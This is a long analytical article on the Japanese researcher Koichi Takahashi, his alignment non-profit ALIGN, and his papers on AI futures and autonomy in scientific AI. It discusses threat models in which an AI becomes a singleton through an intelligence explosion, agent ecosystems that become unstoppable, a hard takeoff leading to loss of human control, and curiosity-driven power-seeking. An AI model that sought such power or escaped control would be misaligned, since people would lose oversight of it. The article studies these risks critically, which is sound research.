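# Koichi Takahashi's public case on AI risk and alignment in Japan

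## Who Takahashi is and what he has said in public

Koichi Takahashi (高橋恒一, also 髙橋恒一) is a computational biologist at RIKEN, a large national research institute in Japan, and chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit. He combines AI with robots so that machines can plan and run biological experiments. Since 2018 he has argued to Japanese researchers, officials and citizens that advanced AI could escape human control, and that Japan should study how to make an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend and value, a field called AI alignment.

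He has made few public statements on the subject, mainly in a paper on possible AI futures, another on AI that does scientific research, a handful of talks and an interview. In most of them he discusses AI in science, his field, and raises the long-term dangers as one topic among several.

### Career

Takahashi works in computational systems biology, which uses computer models to study how genes, proteins and chemical reactions interact in living cells. In the slides for a talk in Yokohama, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024), he introduces himself with one achievement, an AI-driven robot that found good conditions for turning iPS cells into retinal pigment epithelium. iPS cells are ordinary body cells that biologists have reset so that they can grow into other types. The retinal pigment epithelium is a thin layer at the back of the eye that supports the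 light-sensing cells.

The conversion depends on many settings, and skilled specialists used to need years to tune them. In *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, a paper in Japanese, Takahashi explains how a group centred on RIKEN's biosystems laboratory shortened the work by pairing a humanoid laboratory robot with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to pick the most promising settings to try next. The robot tried about 150 of roughly 300 million possible combinations, and the search took months. (The paper's reference list dates the journal article on the robot to 2022. The Yokohama slides say 2020, which looks like a mistake.) People still chose the range of settings and the measure of success. Takahashi's main question in his later writing on science is how much of that choosing a machine could take over, and this question also connects his laboratory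 work to his concern about control.

Takahashi holds several posts. RIKEN's *What if an AI won a Nobel Prize?*, a page of interviews with its researchers, gives his current title as Project Director of the Common Infrastructure and Technology project, part of AGIS, RIKEN's programme to build large AI models for scientific research. *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), the programme of the Yokohama event, which the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) put online, lists him as a project professor at Keio University and an expert committee member of a group at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. That group studies artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person.

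He is also affiliated with the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, chaired by the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa. Yamakawa described its beginnings in an interview with Ono (小野, 2015), *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか?*. In the summer of 2013, he and two colleagues began to discuss whether progress in deep learning and neuroscience had made brain-like AI feasible, and at the end of that year they started a study group on "whole brain architecture". So Takahashi's worries about advanced AI come from inside the field. He belongs to a circle that wants to build general AI, and at RIKEN he runs a project to make scientific AI more capable.

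Takahashi's contact with government goes back to at least 2017, when the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which handles telecommunications policy, published draft AI research and development guidelines for international discussion. He says in his slides that he took part as an expert, but not what he contributed, so the guidelines cannot count as a statement of his own views.

### The terms and their Japanese names

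Alignment has no single agreed definition, and Takahashi showed two on screen in Yokohama. The first, from a scientific report that the British government published in 2024, requires an AI system's goals and behaviour to match its developer's values and intentions. The second, by the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, requires systems to "robustly act in our collective interests". A system that served a developer who wanted to mislead the public would meet the first definition but not the second.

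Japanese writers mostly borrow the English word "alignment". In the book-length introduction to AI risk *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景*, the pseudonymous bioshok3 (2024) writes that the spelling has not settled between アライメント and アラインメント, and that 整合 ("bringing into agreement") is a possible translation. Takahashi's paper on scientific AI uses アライメント in the Japanese name of ALIGN.

The usual Japanese term for AGI is 汎用人工知能, literally "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking, is 超知能. Takahashi uses 超知能 in the same paper for AI whose reasoning surpasses that of humans. A program can beat everyone at one task, as chess programs have done for decades, without being AGI or superintelligent.

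"Existential risk" is harder to translate into Japanese. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a threat of the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or of permanent and drastic damage to its prospects. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could therefore count even if everyone survived, while a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would not count if humanity recovered. bioshok3 writes 存亡リスク, where 存亡 means "survival or ruin". In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI*, Yamakawa (山川, 2024) writes 存在論的リスク, where 存在論的 is the philosophical term for "ontological". Ordinary readers can tell what is at stake from the first translation but need the second explained.

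Takahashi's paper on scientific AI contains neither Japanese rendering of "existential risk". He calls the danger a 社会的なカタストロフィー (social catastrophe). The English version of his 2018 paper doesn't use the phrase "existential risk" either, so the Japanese original is unlikely to show which rendering he prefers. He did use the English word "existential" in Yokohama, on a slide about "catastrophic/existential/long-term risks from future AI". The slide lists uncontrollable AI alongside autonomous weapons, state surveillance, and biological and cyber attacks. This grouping is looser than Bostrom's definition, since most of these could do enormous harm and still leave humanity with a future. The slide doesn't show how likely Takahashi thinks human extinction is.

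### The founding of ALIGN

Takahashi describes ALIGN as a non-profit that wants "to create an ecosystem of researchers and practitioners" who will help society adopt AI harmoniously. It does research, builds a community in the field and speaks to the wider public. Its cofounder, Ryota Kanai, runs Araya, an AI and neuroscience company. Kanai was also involved in an earlier effort. According to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Araya held Japan's first conference on alignment in 2023, a two-day meeting planned for 30 to 40 people.

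ALIGN was almost certainly founded in 2023. Takahashi gives that year in the abstract for his talk, which OIST printed in the forum's programme. His slides for the talk, dated 30 June 2024, give the founding date as September 2024, which was still two months away. Yet they also list webinars, study groups and about 100 active members in ALIGN's online workspace. The slides contain a similar error about the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, whose founding they also place in 2024. September 2023 would fit both the abstract and the slides if the slides have one wrong digit, but only the year has direct support.

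A later celebration may have added to the confusion. In *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Kadoi reports on a symposium to mark ALIGN's establishment. Speakers from industry, government and academia said there that they wanted to work together. The Japan AI Safety Institute, which opened only in 2024, was represented. In his slides, Takahashi announces a "flagship event" for 9 September 2024 with guests from the same three groups. If that was the symposium, it took place about a year after ALIGN was founded.

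In June 2024 ALIGN had three directors besides Takahashi and Kanai: Yamakawa, Ippei Fujisawa of Araya and Yusuke Hayashi. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety in the United States, was an external adviser. A year later, Hayashi (2025) still listed Takahashi as ALIGN's 代表 (head) in slides for a Japanese audience.

The members do not all hold the same views. Yamakawa (2024) argues that people should recognise superintelligent AI as a bearer of rights and that the two sides should adjust to each other, which he calls mutual alignment. Takahashi's slides list a related proposal by Yamakawa among the members' projects, but Takahashi does not argue for it there or in his two papers. On 1 January 2026 the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) opened an "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter", which grew out of a manifesto for humans and AIs living together. The manifesto's author had published it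 in a personal capacity in June 2025, and the announcement does not show what Takahashi thinks of it.

### Papers, talks and an interview

Takahashi wrote about AI as a tool for scientific discovery before he wrote about its dangers. In 2016 he and three colleagues presented a paper on speeding up science with AI at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, and a book chapter on "AI-driven science" followed in 2017.

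He turned to the long-term future at the same society's conference in Kagoshima in June 2018. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sorts the possible outcomes of AI development into four scenarios and asks which physical and technical limits would determine which one occurs. The society's journal published a revised version in November 2018. Both were in Japanese, and an English translation appeared only in 2023. Some wording differs slightly between versions. For example, Takahashi's English abstract in the 2018 proceedings has an "Ecological scenario" where the translation has an "ecosystem scenario".

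Takahashi's paper reached Japanese AI researchers early, when AI safety had hardly any organised following in the country. According to *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gatherings on the subject started there in 2018 and became regular only in 2023. It is less clear whether he already thought of the paper as alignment research. "AI alignment" is the first keyword in the English version, but he could have added it in 2023, when the term was far better known.

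Takahashi returned to science in his next public statements, made online on 6 July 2022 to eight members of a subcommittee on open science at the Science Council of Japan (日本学術会議), the body that represents the country's scientists. The minutes, *オープンサイエンス・データ利活用推進小委員会（第25期・第5回）議事要旨* (2022), list his subject as AI-driven science and its effects on scholarship and society. Takahashi, then a team leader at RIKEN, presented a project that treats a biology experiment as a kind of programming, with physical things in place of data. Researchers would write the procedure in a special language and robots would carry it out, even remotely. He suggested that if laboratories then released the procedure and result together at once, the way science gives credit for research could change.

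One of the eight, Kazuhiro Hayashi, also helped write up a lecture by Takahashi for the final 2022 issue of *STI Horizon*, a magazine on science and technology policy. The title is about how AI could change the practice of science. Through the two talks, Takahashi reached people who shape Japanese research policy, though neither title mentions alignment or loss of control.

Takahashi had the idea for the Japanese paper on levels of autonomy in February 2020, at a London workshop where the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, brought together researchers who wanted to build an "AI scientist". He wrote it up for RIKEN's strategy office in 2021 and 2022, and presented a version to the Japanese society's AGI group in 2022. The current text is undated but cites a preprint from September 2024, so he must have finished it after that. He says the scale itself, which ranks scientific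 AI by how little human instruction it needs, has not changed since the RIKEN report. The commentary around the scale is newer and covers systems from 2024.

Takahashi gave the Yokohama talk on 30 June 2024, at a public forum attached to the World Congress on Computational Intelligence, a large academic conference. He argued that Japan pays too little attention to long-term risks from AI and introduced ALIGN as a response. The talks were in English, with AI translation into Japanese planned, and the organisers expected citizens and students as well as experts. Takahashi spoke between Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI. His place on the programme is weak evidence of outside demand for his message, because he was one of the forum's eight co-organisers and ALIGN was a sponsor.

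The most recent item is the RIKEN interview, "AI takes nothing away from science". It too is undated, but it was online by June 2026. The science journalist Akihico Mori conducted it while using generative AI to design a logo for the AGIS programme. Mori also describes going to a 2025 event that another interviewee had recommended, so the conversations took place in or shortly before that year. Takahashi speaks as a director of AGIS. He accepts that human science and AI science may diverge, but treats this as an opportunity, and he does not discuss alignment or human extinction.

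Searches under both spellings of his name found no posts by Takahashi on X, although ALIGN has an account there. The text of the *STI Horizon* lecture was not found either; its title and date come from the reference list of his paper on autonomy.

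## Four possible futures and the limits that decide between them

In the five-page 2018 paper, Takahashi says he is not trying to predict the future, and he gives no dates or probabilities for his four scenarios. The keywords he gave the conference that year were intelligence explosion, technological singularity and AI ecosystem, so "AI alignment" was added later.

### Four assumptions

Takahashi makes four assumptions. First, people will build any technology the laws of physics allow if they invest enough in it. Second, someone will invest in any technology that promises an economic or other benefit, though some technologies require others first, as the telephone required the microphone. Third, inventions spread at a constant rate, so eventually everyone has them. Fourth, when one competitor pulls ahead, the balance of power returns to an equilibrium over time, unless a chance event settles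 the outcome first.

Takahashi assumes that inventions spread and balance returns, so rivals normally catch up. This assumption already makes a world ruled by one AI less likely. People who fear that outcome often expect the leading developer to keep its methods secret, or its lead to grow as its AI speeds up further research. Anyone who doubts that rivals normally catch up will find a takeover by one AI more likely than the rest of Takahashi's argument suggests.

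### The four scenarios

Two of the scenarios come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The first is the singleton scenario. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government could meet that definition. In Takahashi's scenario, the agency is an AI that improves itself repeatedly, as if without limit, until it holds a decisive strategic advantage.

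Bostrom's book describes that advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination". Takahashi defines it more narrowly, as having an effective answer to every possible move by opponents. This ties the idea to computation, because answering every move requires the ability to predict every move. His definition also makes a singleton harder to reach. Conquerors have often won because their opponents missed a good reply, and an AI could take over the world in the same way without meeting Takahashi's definition.

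In the multipolar scenario, which also comes from Bostrom, a singleton is technically possible but some other constraint prevents it. Takahashi's main example is an international treaty that governments sign because they recognise the danger. Terrorism, or a shift in power among the developers or the AIs, could still let one agent become a singleton.

In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems reach a performance limit before any of them can gain a decisive advantage. Many agents then operate side by side and depend on one another. People depend on them too, so nobody can shut the network down, just as nobody can now shut down the internet or the power grid. If the agents or the links between them are complex enough, nobody can predict what the network will do.

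In the upper-bound scenario, machines never reach the human level, even when other machines design them, and they never learn to operate without human instructions. Takahashi uses this scenario to collect the arguments of people who doubt that engineers can build human-level AI.

The idea of an AI ecosystem predates Takahashi's 2018 paper. He cites his colleague Yamakawa for part of the description, and Inoue traces the idea to an interview Yamakawa gave in 2017. Inoue also writes, in the January 2026 workshop paper *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, that nearly all conceivable situations converge on the singleton, multipolar and ecosystem scenarios, citing the 2018 paper and a 2025 essay by K. Takahashi on ALIGN's website in support. In 2018 Takahashi made the weaker claim that his four scenarios were "major" possibilities. His main addition to Bostrom's and Yamakawa's work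 is the attempt to derive all four scenarios from one set of six constraints.

### Limits on a single machine

Takahashi uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to cope with many kinds of task, including exceptions and changes in the surroundings. He argues that human-level versatility is physically possible in a machine if a system that performs the same computations as the brain's neural connections would also have the brain's abilities. He leaves open how much research building such a machine would take, and how much of human versatility depends on having a body and learning from an environment.

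This leaves the upper-bound scenario dependent on cost. If people eventually build whatever physics allows, and physics allows human-level AI, then no inherent limit can keep machines below that level for good. For Takahashi, the open question is ultimately whether such AI can be built at a realistic cost.

Takahashi's constraint on self-improvement concerns whether an agent can design a better agent than itself with the same computing power, which he treats as an engineering question about modularity. For example, if a system has ten parts with ten possible designs each, and every part affects every other, a designer faces ten billion combinations. If the parts are almost independent, the designer can improve them one at a time, in about a hundred tests. Takahashi calls such a system "nearly decomposable", a term from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. He adds that nobody has tested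 whether engineers could build human-level intelligence this way, or whether the human brain's wiring has this structure. A program could also evolve better designs by trial and error, but it would need time to simulate each candidate.

Takahashi works out the energy constraint in numbers. A computer that erases information must give off some heat. The minimum, called the Landauer limit, is k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 per bit, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, this gives

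1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87×10⁻²¹ J.

A switch in a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ J, according to a 2017 article that Takahashi cites. He says this is about 10,000 times the limit, but the ratio is closer to 3,500, which gives 10,000 only when rounded to the nearest power of ten.

Takahashi's figure of 10⁻¹⁸ J for the minimum energy of a 10-bit arithmetic operation is further off and at least ten times too high. He estimates that an operation at a precision of N bits loses between N and N log N bits of information. For N = 10 that is between 10 and about 33 bits, which puts the minimum between 3×10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁹ J.

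The errors don't undermine his conclusion. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second on about 10 W, or 10⁻¹⁵ J per operation. That is a thousand times his minimum and about ten thousand times the corrected one. If his rough figure for the brain is anywhere near right, the physical minimum is far too low to prevent a machine from matching the brain on the same power.

Takahashi also infers that conventional computers would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance. This is fair for the chips he describes, since an operation that takes a hundred switches already uses as much energy as one of the brain's operations. But the Landauer limit caps the computation per joule, and an AI can use more joules. A 100-megawatt data centre that only matched the brain's efficiency would, by this measure, do the work of ten million brains. The energy limit therefore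 gives people little protection against machines that outthink them. It matters more between AIs with similar power supplies. It also doesn't apply to reversible computing, which erases no information, though Takahashi says it is uncertain when such computers will be available.

An agent that already makes good use of its hardware can get much faster only with more resources or better hardware, and better hardware may require new physical experiments. Each experiment takes as long as the physical process it studies, so more laboratories would let an AI run more experiments at once but wouldn't shorten any of them. Simulation can be quicker when it involves no new physics. But to discover new properties of matter, a computer must usually simulate a finer level of detail than the phenomenon itself, which takes longer than the real process. Of the six constraints, this one is closest to Takahashi's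 laboratory work, where a robot can handle cells day and night but still has to wait for them to grow.

### Limits on one AI's lead over others

The constraint on relative advantage applies where agents compete with roughly similar amounts of matter and energy. None of them has full information, so the agent that predicts the others sooner has an edge. Takahashi argues that to keep this edge, it must predict further ahead than the time its target needs to react and the time its messages need to travel. He claims that extra computing power "generally" brings only logarithmic gains, because the computation needed for many problems grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of variables. On this view, an agent would need an overwhelming lead in computing power to be sure of winning.

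Takahashi's claim holds for exponential problems. If a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, 100 times the computing power adds log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 variables, so an agent that could handle 50 can now handle about 57. The claim is wrong for polynomial problems. If the number of steps grows as n², 100 times the power lets the agent handle a problem ten times as large, with 500 variables instead of 50. Takahashi doesn't show that contests between AIs depend on exponential problems. The size of the problems an agent can solve also doesn't determine how much it benefits from solving them. In a race to find a flaw in a rival's software, for example, being slightly faster may be enough.

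In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the 1999 conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman. It changes little in practice even for 3-SAT, because the algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

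Takahashi allows for an exception to his argument about relative advantage. An agent might gain a large lead by luck and make it permanent before the others catch up. He calls this a "frozen accident", a term biologists use for chance events that later evolution cannot undo.

Takahashi's constraint on locality comes from the speed of light. If an AI had computers on opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 km apart along the surface, a message travelling at 300,000 km a second would take about 67 milliseconds to get from one to the other. A rival housed in a building 300 metres across could send a signal from end to end in a microsecond, about 67,000 times faster. These distances are illustrative, and real networks are slower. Takahashi supports the point with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because any agent that waits for distant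 information loses the same time whether or not it is conscious.

An AI could try to avoid the delay by placing copies of itself around the world in advance and letting them act on forecasts. Takahashi replies with two results from distributed computing. According to the CAP theorem, when the connection between two copies of a database breaks, the copies must either stop answering or risk contradicting each other. According to the FLP impossibility result, when messages can take any length of time, computers trying to agree on something can't be guaranteed to finish if even one of them might fail. Takahashi grants that engineers can often get around both problems by waiting, but an agent in a fast contest doesn't have time to wait. His reply is strongest where copies must agree before they act, which copies with the same goal and a plan made in advance may seldom need to do.

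### Which constraint opens which branch

Whether the world leaves the upper-bound scenario depends on machine autonomy and self-improvement. It could leave if engineers design either a machine with human-like abilities at a realistic cost or a less capable machine that improves itself to that level and beyond. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is evidence against the upper-bound scenario, because an AI that settles a question experts had left open since 1999 has at least human-level ability in that field. The result doesn't show whether machines can work without human instructions. Takahashi later created a scale from 0 to 6 for the autonomy of scientific AI.

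Autonomy also separates the upper-bound scenario from the ecosystem scenario. Once machines can perceive, judge and act without instructions, Takahashi expects them to spread to almost every part of society, because a machine is more useful the longer it can work alone. The machines need not be very intelligent; he allows for ecosystems with intelligence below, at and above the human level.

To become a singleton, an agent must overcome or avoid all the remaining limits. It has to predict its rivals and its environment, including any disturbances that might upset its plans. Takahashi describes two routes. In an "outward intelligence explosion", the agent gains control of, for example, most of the world's computing resources, and must overcome the constraints on relative advantage and locality. He considers the conditions for this very strict. In an "inward intelligence explosion", the agent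 rebuilds its own hardware and so expands an initial lead exponentially. The constraint on physical infrastructure is critical to this route, and Takahashi leaves open when an AI could overcome it. If the limits from energy and the speed of light no longer applied, only hardware renewal and relative advantage would still prevent a singleton. He thinks the energy limit is more likely to be overcome than the speed-of-light limit.

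No physical limit decides between the multipolar and singleton scenarios. Takahashi expects autonomous agents to seek more computers and sensors, because better predictions help with almost any goal. He suggests that which scenario follows may depend on whether designers can curb that tendency. This is the closest he comes in 2018 to treating alignment as a technical problem. It fits only loosely with his description of the multipolar scenario, in which treaties provide the restraint. He also says the multipolar world could be seen as an ecosystem of superintelligences, which differs from the ecosystem scenario only because one of them might still win.

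Takahashi applies the same tests to four routes to superintelligence that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described in 1993. His paper mostly concerns the first, in which computers "awaken". A computer network that awakened would react slowly because of its size. People who joined their brains to machines, or improved themselves through biotechnology, would start at the human level and stay within the ecosystem scenario unless they began to renew their physical parts.

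Most of these limits make a singleton harder to reach, though Takahashi doesn't say which future is most likely. Eight years later, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) judged a world of many AIs more probable on similar grounds, including physical limits on hardware, small gaps between competitors and less-than-proportional returns to intelligence. "Less than proportional" is a safer claim than Takahashi's "logarithmic" because it holds even in the polynomial example, where 100 times the computing power handles a problem only ten times as large.

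### Losing control without a singleton

People could lose control even if every limit holds and no AI ever gains a decisive advantage, because the constraints on relative advantage and locality restrict only what one AI can do to other AIs with similar resources. Takahashi puts the response time of the human brain at about 100 milliseconds. The AI with computers on opposite sides of the Earth needs about 133 milliseconds for a round trip, so it would be far too slow to compete with a compact rival but about as quick as a person. Competing AIs might keep one another in check, but Takahashi gives no reason to think this would protect people.

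In the 2018 conference abstract, Takahashi calls the agents in an AI ecosystem "practically unstoppable". They become unstoppable because people rely on them, and large numbers alone are not enough. In 2026 more than a million AI agents registered within days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, according to *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*. Moltbook's owners could have closed the site without stopping hospitals or banks. Agents that ran hospitals and banks would be much harder to switch off, even if each was less capable than a person.

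Takahashi's comparison with the power grid also allows a calmer reading, in which people can still control a system they can no longer switch off. Society can't do without the grid, yet engineers regulate it, repair it and replace it piece by piece. The greater danger in his scenario is that nobody can predict what the network will do. He says this applies if the network is complex "to a certain degree", but doesn't say how complex that is or how much people could still steer it. Millidge noted a similar gap in the wider field, writing in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that futures with many AIs remain "fairly underexplored".

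Inoue is much more hopeful and calls the ecosystem arguably the most desirable of the three scenarios in the workshop paper. If the agents depend on one another, a collapse would threaten each agent's goals, so each has a reason to compromise and keep the network stable. Inoue lists ways this could fail, such as agents pursuing short-term gains or errors spreading between agents. But even a stable network could be bad for people if they relied on the agents while the agents relied mainly on each other, because the agents would then have little reason to compromise with people. Takahashi expects agents to depend on both human society and one another, but he does not ask which dependence would be stronger.

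## AI that does its own research, and the question of when

Autonomy was one of the six constraints in the 2018 paper. In *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, Takahashi divides autonomy in scientific research into levels. He reasons that people automate a task so that they can stop giving instructions, so a machine is more valuable if it needs instructions less often and less directly. Cruise control saves a driver some effort, and a car that needs only a destination saves far more. SAE, an American engineering society, ranks self-driving cars from 0 to 5 along these lines. Takahashi's scale runs from 0 to 6 because a scientific AI might one day choose its own goals.

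### The seven levels

| Level | What the machine does | What people still supply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculates | The program | ENIAC, an early computer, working out the paths of artillery shells in 1946 |
| 1 | Searches a closed system | The search space and a way to score solutions | Go programs and automated theorem provers |
| 2 | Searches an open system | The range to search and a way to score solutions | The RIKEN robot that found conditions for making retinal cells |
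| 3 | Forms and tests hypotheses in a fixed format | The format, a method for generating the first model and a way to score new information | Ross King's robot, which improves a model of yeast |
| 4 | Forms and tests hypotheses in any format | The subject and a way to score new information | Sakana AI's system for machine-learning research, in that field only |
| 5 | Plans the research | The goal | Hypothetical: Bostrom's "oracle", an AI that answers people's questions |
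| 6 | Chooses its own goals | Nothing | Hypothetical: the "metahumans" of a Ted Chiang story |

A computer can score every candidate by itself in a closed system, but in an open one each candidate has to be tested by experiment, so a Level 2 system usually needs a robot. A robot at the University of Liverpool ran about 700 experiments in a week and found a better photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a chemical reaction.

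The scale doesn't measure intelligence or the difficulty of the problem. Takahashi expects that an AI could reach Level 4 on trivial questions while staying at Level 2 on complex ones. An artificial cell that built its own simple model of its surroundings to survive would count as Level 6, though it would be far less intelligent than a person. He admits that the number of levels is partly arbitrary. He chose these levels to serve as a roadmap and to make the social effects easier to discuss.

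### Why human and AI science could split at Level 4

King's robot is an example of Level 3, where people still choose the format of the model. The robot switches off a yeast gene, measures how fast the cells grow and compares the result with its model's prediction. Then it picks the gene for which the prediction is least certain. After many rounds the model may be too complicated for anyone to grasp as a whole, but the format still lets a biologist read it part by part.

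A Level 4 system can change the format. Astronomers did this when they explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by assuming an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Physicists did the same when they assumed an undetected particle, the neutrino, to explain a form of radioactive decay. A machine that did this would need new symbols and a way to connect them to its measurements. Philosophers and AI researchers call making that connection the symbol grounding problem. At Level 3, a human designer solves it in advance by deciding which reading stands for which variable.

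At Level 4, the AI has to make the connection itself. Takahashi argues that in experimental science it can do so only through the robot it uses to act on the world, which becomes its body. Human concepts grew out of human bodies, so an AI with a different body would build different concepts. People might then find its explanations hard or impossible to follow. Takahashi suggests that an AI begins to "understand" what it studies only at this level, and that its understanding would differ from ours.

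Japanese researchers were already discussing such a split. In slides for a January 2021 workshop on AI and science, the philosopher Makoto Kureha distinguished "alien science", which understands the world in a non-human way, from the "alienation of science", in which science loses its own purposes, such as understanding. Takahashi's argument about bodies explains how alien science could arise, but it doesn't show that the alienation of science must follow, since people could continue their own science alongside that of the machines.

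His best example of Level 4 also weakens the link between that level and science that humans can't read. Sakana AI's 2024 system uses large language models to propose ideas for improving machine learning, edit the code, run the experiments and write papers. It works in ordinary language because its models learned from human writing, so it reached Level 4 within its field without producing unreadable science. Takahashi replies that computer experiments give the system only a limited kind of body, and that it is limited to ideas that its language model can express and turn into code. The distinction is fair, but nobody yet knows how far a language-trained AI could get in a biology laboratory before it needed concepts that human language lacks, and the paper offers no evidence on this.

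### Competition and the hard takeoff

Engineers could try to delay the split by forcing an AI to relate each symbol it adds to its system to concepts already in human science. Takahashi thinks this is possible in theory but doesn't know how much it would reduce performance. If the reduction were large, developers who dropped the rule would gain an advantage over those who kept it, and the attempt to keep AI readable could fail under worldwide competition.

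He also identifies forces that could keep AI research partly understandable to humans. An AI that wants a new instrument must describe it in terms human engineers understand, at least until machines can design and run instruments themselves. An AI that combines several fields will need a common system of concepts that isn't tied to one robot, and people might be able to connect their own knowledge to it. At Level 5, an AI must also interpret the goals people give it, so it needs some compatibility with human concepts to be useful. Commercial pressure would therefore preserve some translation, but it might be only enough for people to give orders and receive results, not to follow the reasoning in between.

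Takahashi argues that AI systems that predict far better than people would spread through society for economic reasons. If people and machines couldn't interpret each other's models, he warns, a trivial event could set off a social catastrophe. He calls this the hard takeoff scenario, which he defines as scientific progress by AI suddenly becoming too fast to follow, so that people lose control.

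The definition is about speed, but most of the argument leading up to it is about opacity, which is a separate danger. A power grid run by an AI that nobody understood could fail disastrously even if AI research had stopped years before. Rapid progress could overwhelm people who understood each step but had no time to respond.

In RIKEN's interview series, Makoto Taiji, the head of AGIS, proposes that researchers balance the opacity of AI models with rigorous experiments and careful records. Testing can show that an opaque model works under the conditions tested, but it offers less protection against the event Takahashi fears, a small trigger that nobody thought to test.

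Takahashi's 2018 paper gives a limit on how fast AI can do research, since no AI can make a physical experiment run faster than the process it studies. This limit applies strongly to biology but less to research on AI itself, where many experiments are programs, which is why Sakana AI could automate the whole research cycle there. A hard takeoff would therefore be more likely to begin in AI research than in Takahashi's own field. He nevertheless advises starting in the laboratory, by working out how researchers, robots and AI should share the cycle of hypothesis and experiment.

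### AI that sets its own goals

Level 6 differs from Level 5 in spontaneity, which Takahashi defines as the ability to generate goals or actions that nobody explicitly programmed. Choosing one research question from countless possible ones requires a value judgement, and he counts curiosity as one. The AI could aim to improve itself, including its physical hardware. He says the effects on humanity are hard to foresee and leaves them for another occasion. In an appendix, he uses two works of science fiction to stretch the reader's imagination.

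In Satoshi Hase's novel *BEATLESS* (2012), AIs have designed better AIs until these far surpass people at research. They produce "red boxes", devices so advanced that no human can understand them. The name comes from redshift, the stretching of light from receding galaxies, because the devices keep moving further from human understanding. Scientists win Nobel Prizes for working out how they function. An international body uses its own AI to monitor the others, and a treaty limits how capable an AI each country may own. The AIs obey their owners, so Takahashi places them at Level 5, or at a potential Level 6 that people hold down to 5. (Hase was among those who commented on an early version of Takahashi's paper.)

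In Ted Chiang's story, which *Nature* published in 2000, metahumans direct their own research and share the results only by digital transfer into the nervous system, because human language can no longer express them. Human scientists interpret these results, take apart metahuman products and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. Parents can have their children genetically altered to communicate with metahumans, but few do, because they fear losing touch with their children. Takahashi puts the metahumans at Level 6. *Implications of Automating Science* (Kureha, 2023) opens with the same story.

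Takahashi's main text tends not to distinguish between losing the ability to understand an AI's science and losing control of the AI. The two works illustrate the difference, though neither is evidence about what superintelligence would do. People understand almost nothing of the machines' science in either world, but they still choose the goals in *BEATLESS*, unlike in Chiang's story. People who can't understand an AI's science will still find it harder to check that the AI obeys, and in *BEATLESS* they rely on another AI to do the checking.

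### Curiosity as a reason to seek control

Takahashi returned to the goals of a self-directed AI in a theoretical paper, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025). He and Hayashi argue that a general, curious AI would tend to seek power, and that curiosity alone could produce this tendency. Researchers usually explain power-seeking as a means to an end, as Takahashi did in 2018.

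They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from rewards. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, and chooses its action by

a<sub>t</sub> = arg max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>ν</sub> w(ν | h) Q*<sub>ν</sub>(h, a).

Here h is the agent's history, w(ν | h) is the weight the agent assigns to environment ν given h, and Q*<sub>ν</sub> is the reward it can expect in ν if it takes action a and then acts optimally. No real computer could carry out this calculation. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible future.

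Empowerment measures how many distinguishable futures an agent can bring about through its choice of actions. If every action has a certain result, an agent that can reach eight different outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. An agent in a cell where every action leads to the same outcome has none. "Variational" empowerment is an estimate of this quantity, and in simplified form the paper's central equation is

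estimated empowerment = empowerment − D(π*, ζ),

where D measures how far the agent's current policy ζ is from the optimal policy π*. As Self-AIXI learns, D shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent ends up maximising empowerment.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the equation. When D reaches zero, the estimate equals the true value, but the true value need not have grown. Suppose an agent earns rewards only for pressing a button that nothing threatens. It can learn to press the button perfectly without gaining any new options. If something did threaten the button, the agent would have a reason to seek control, but only as a means to an end, which is the familiar explanation for seeking power.

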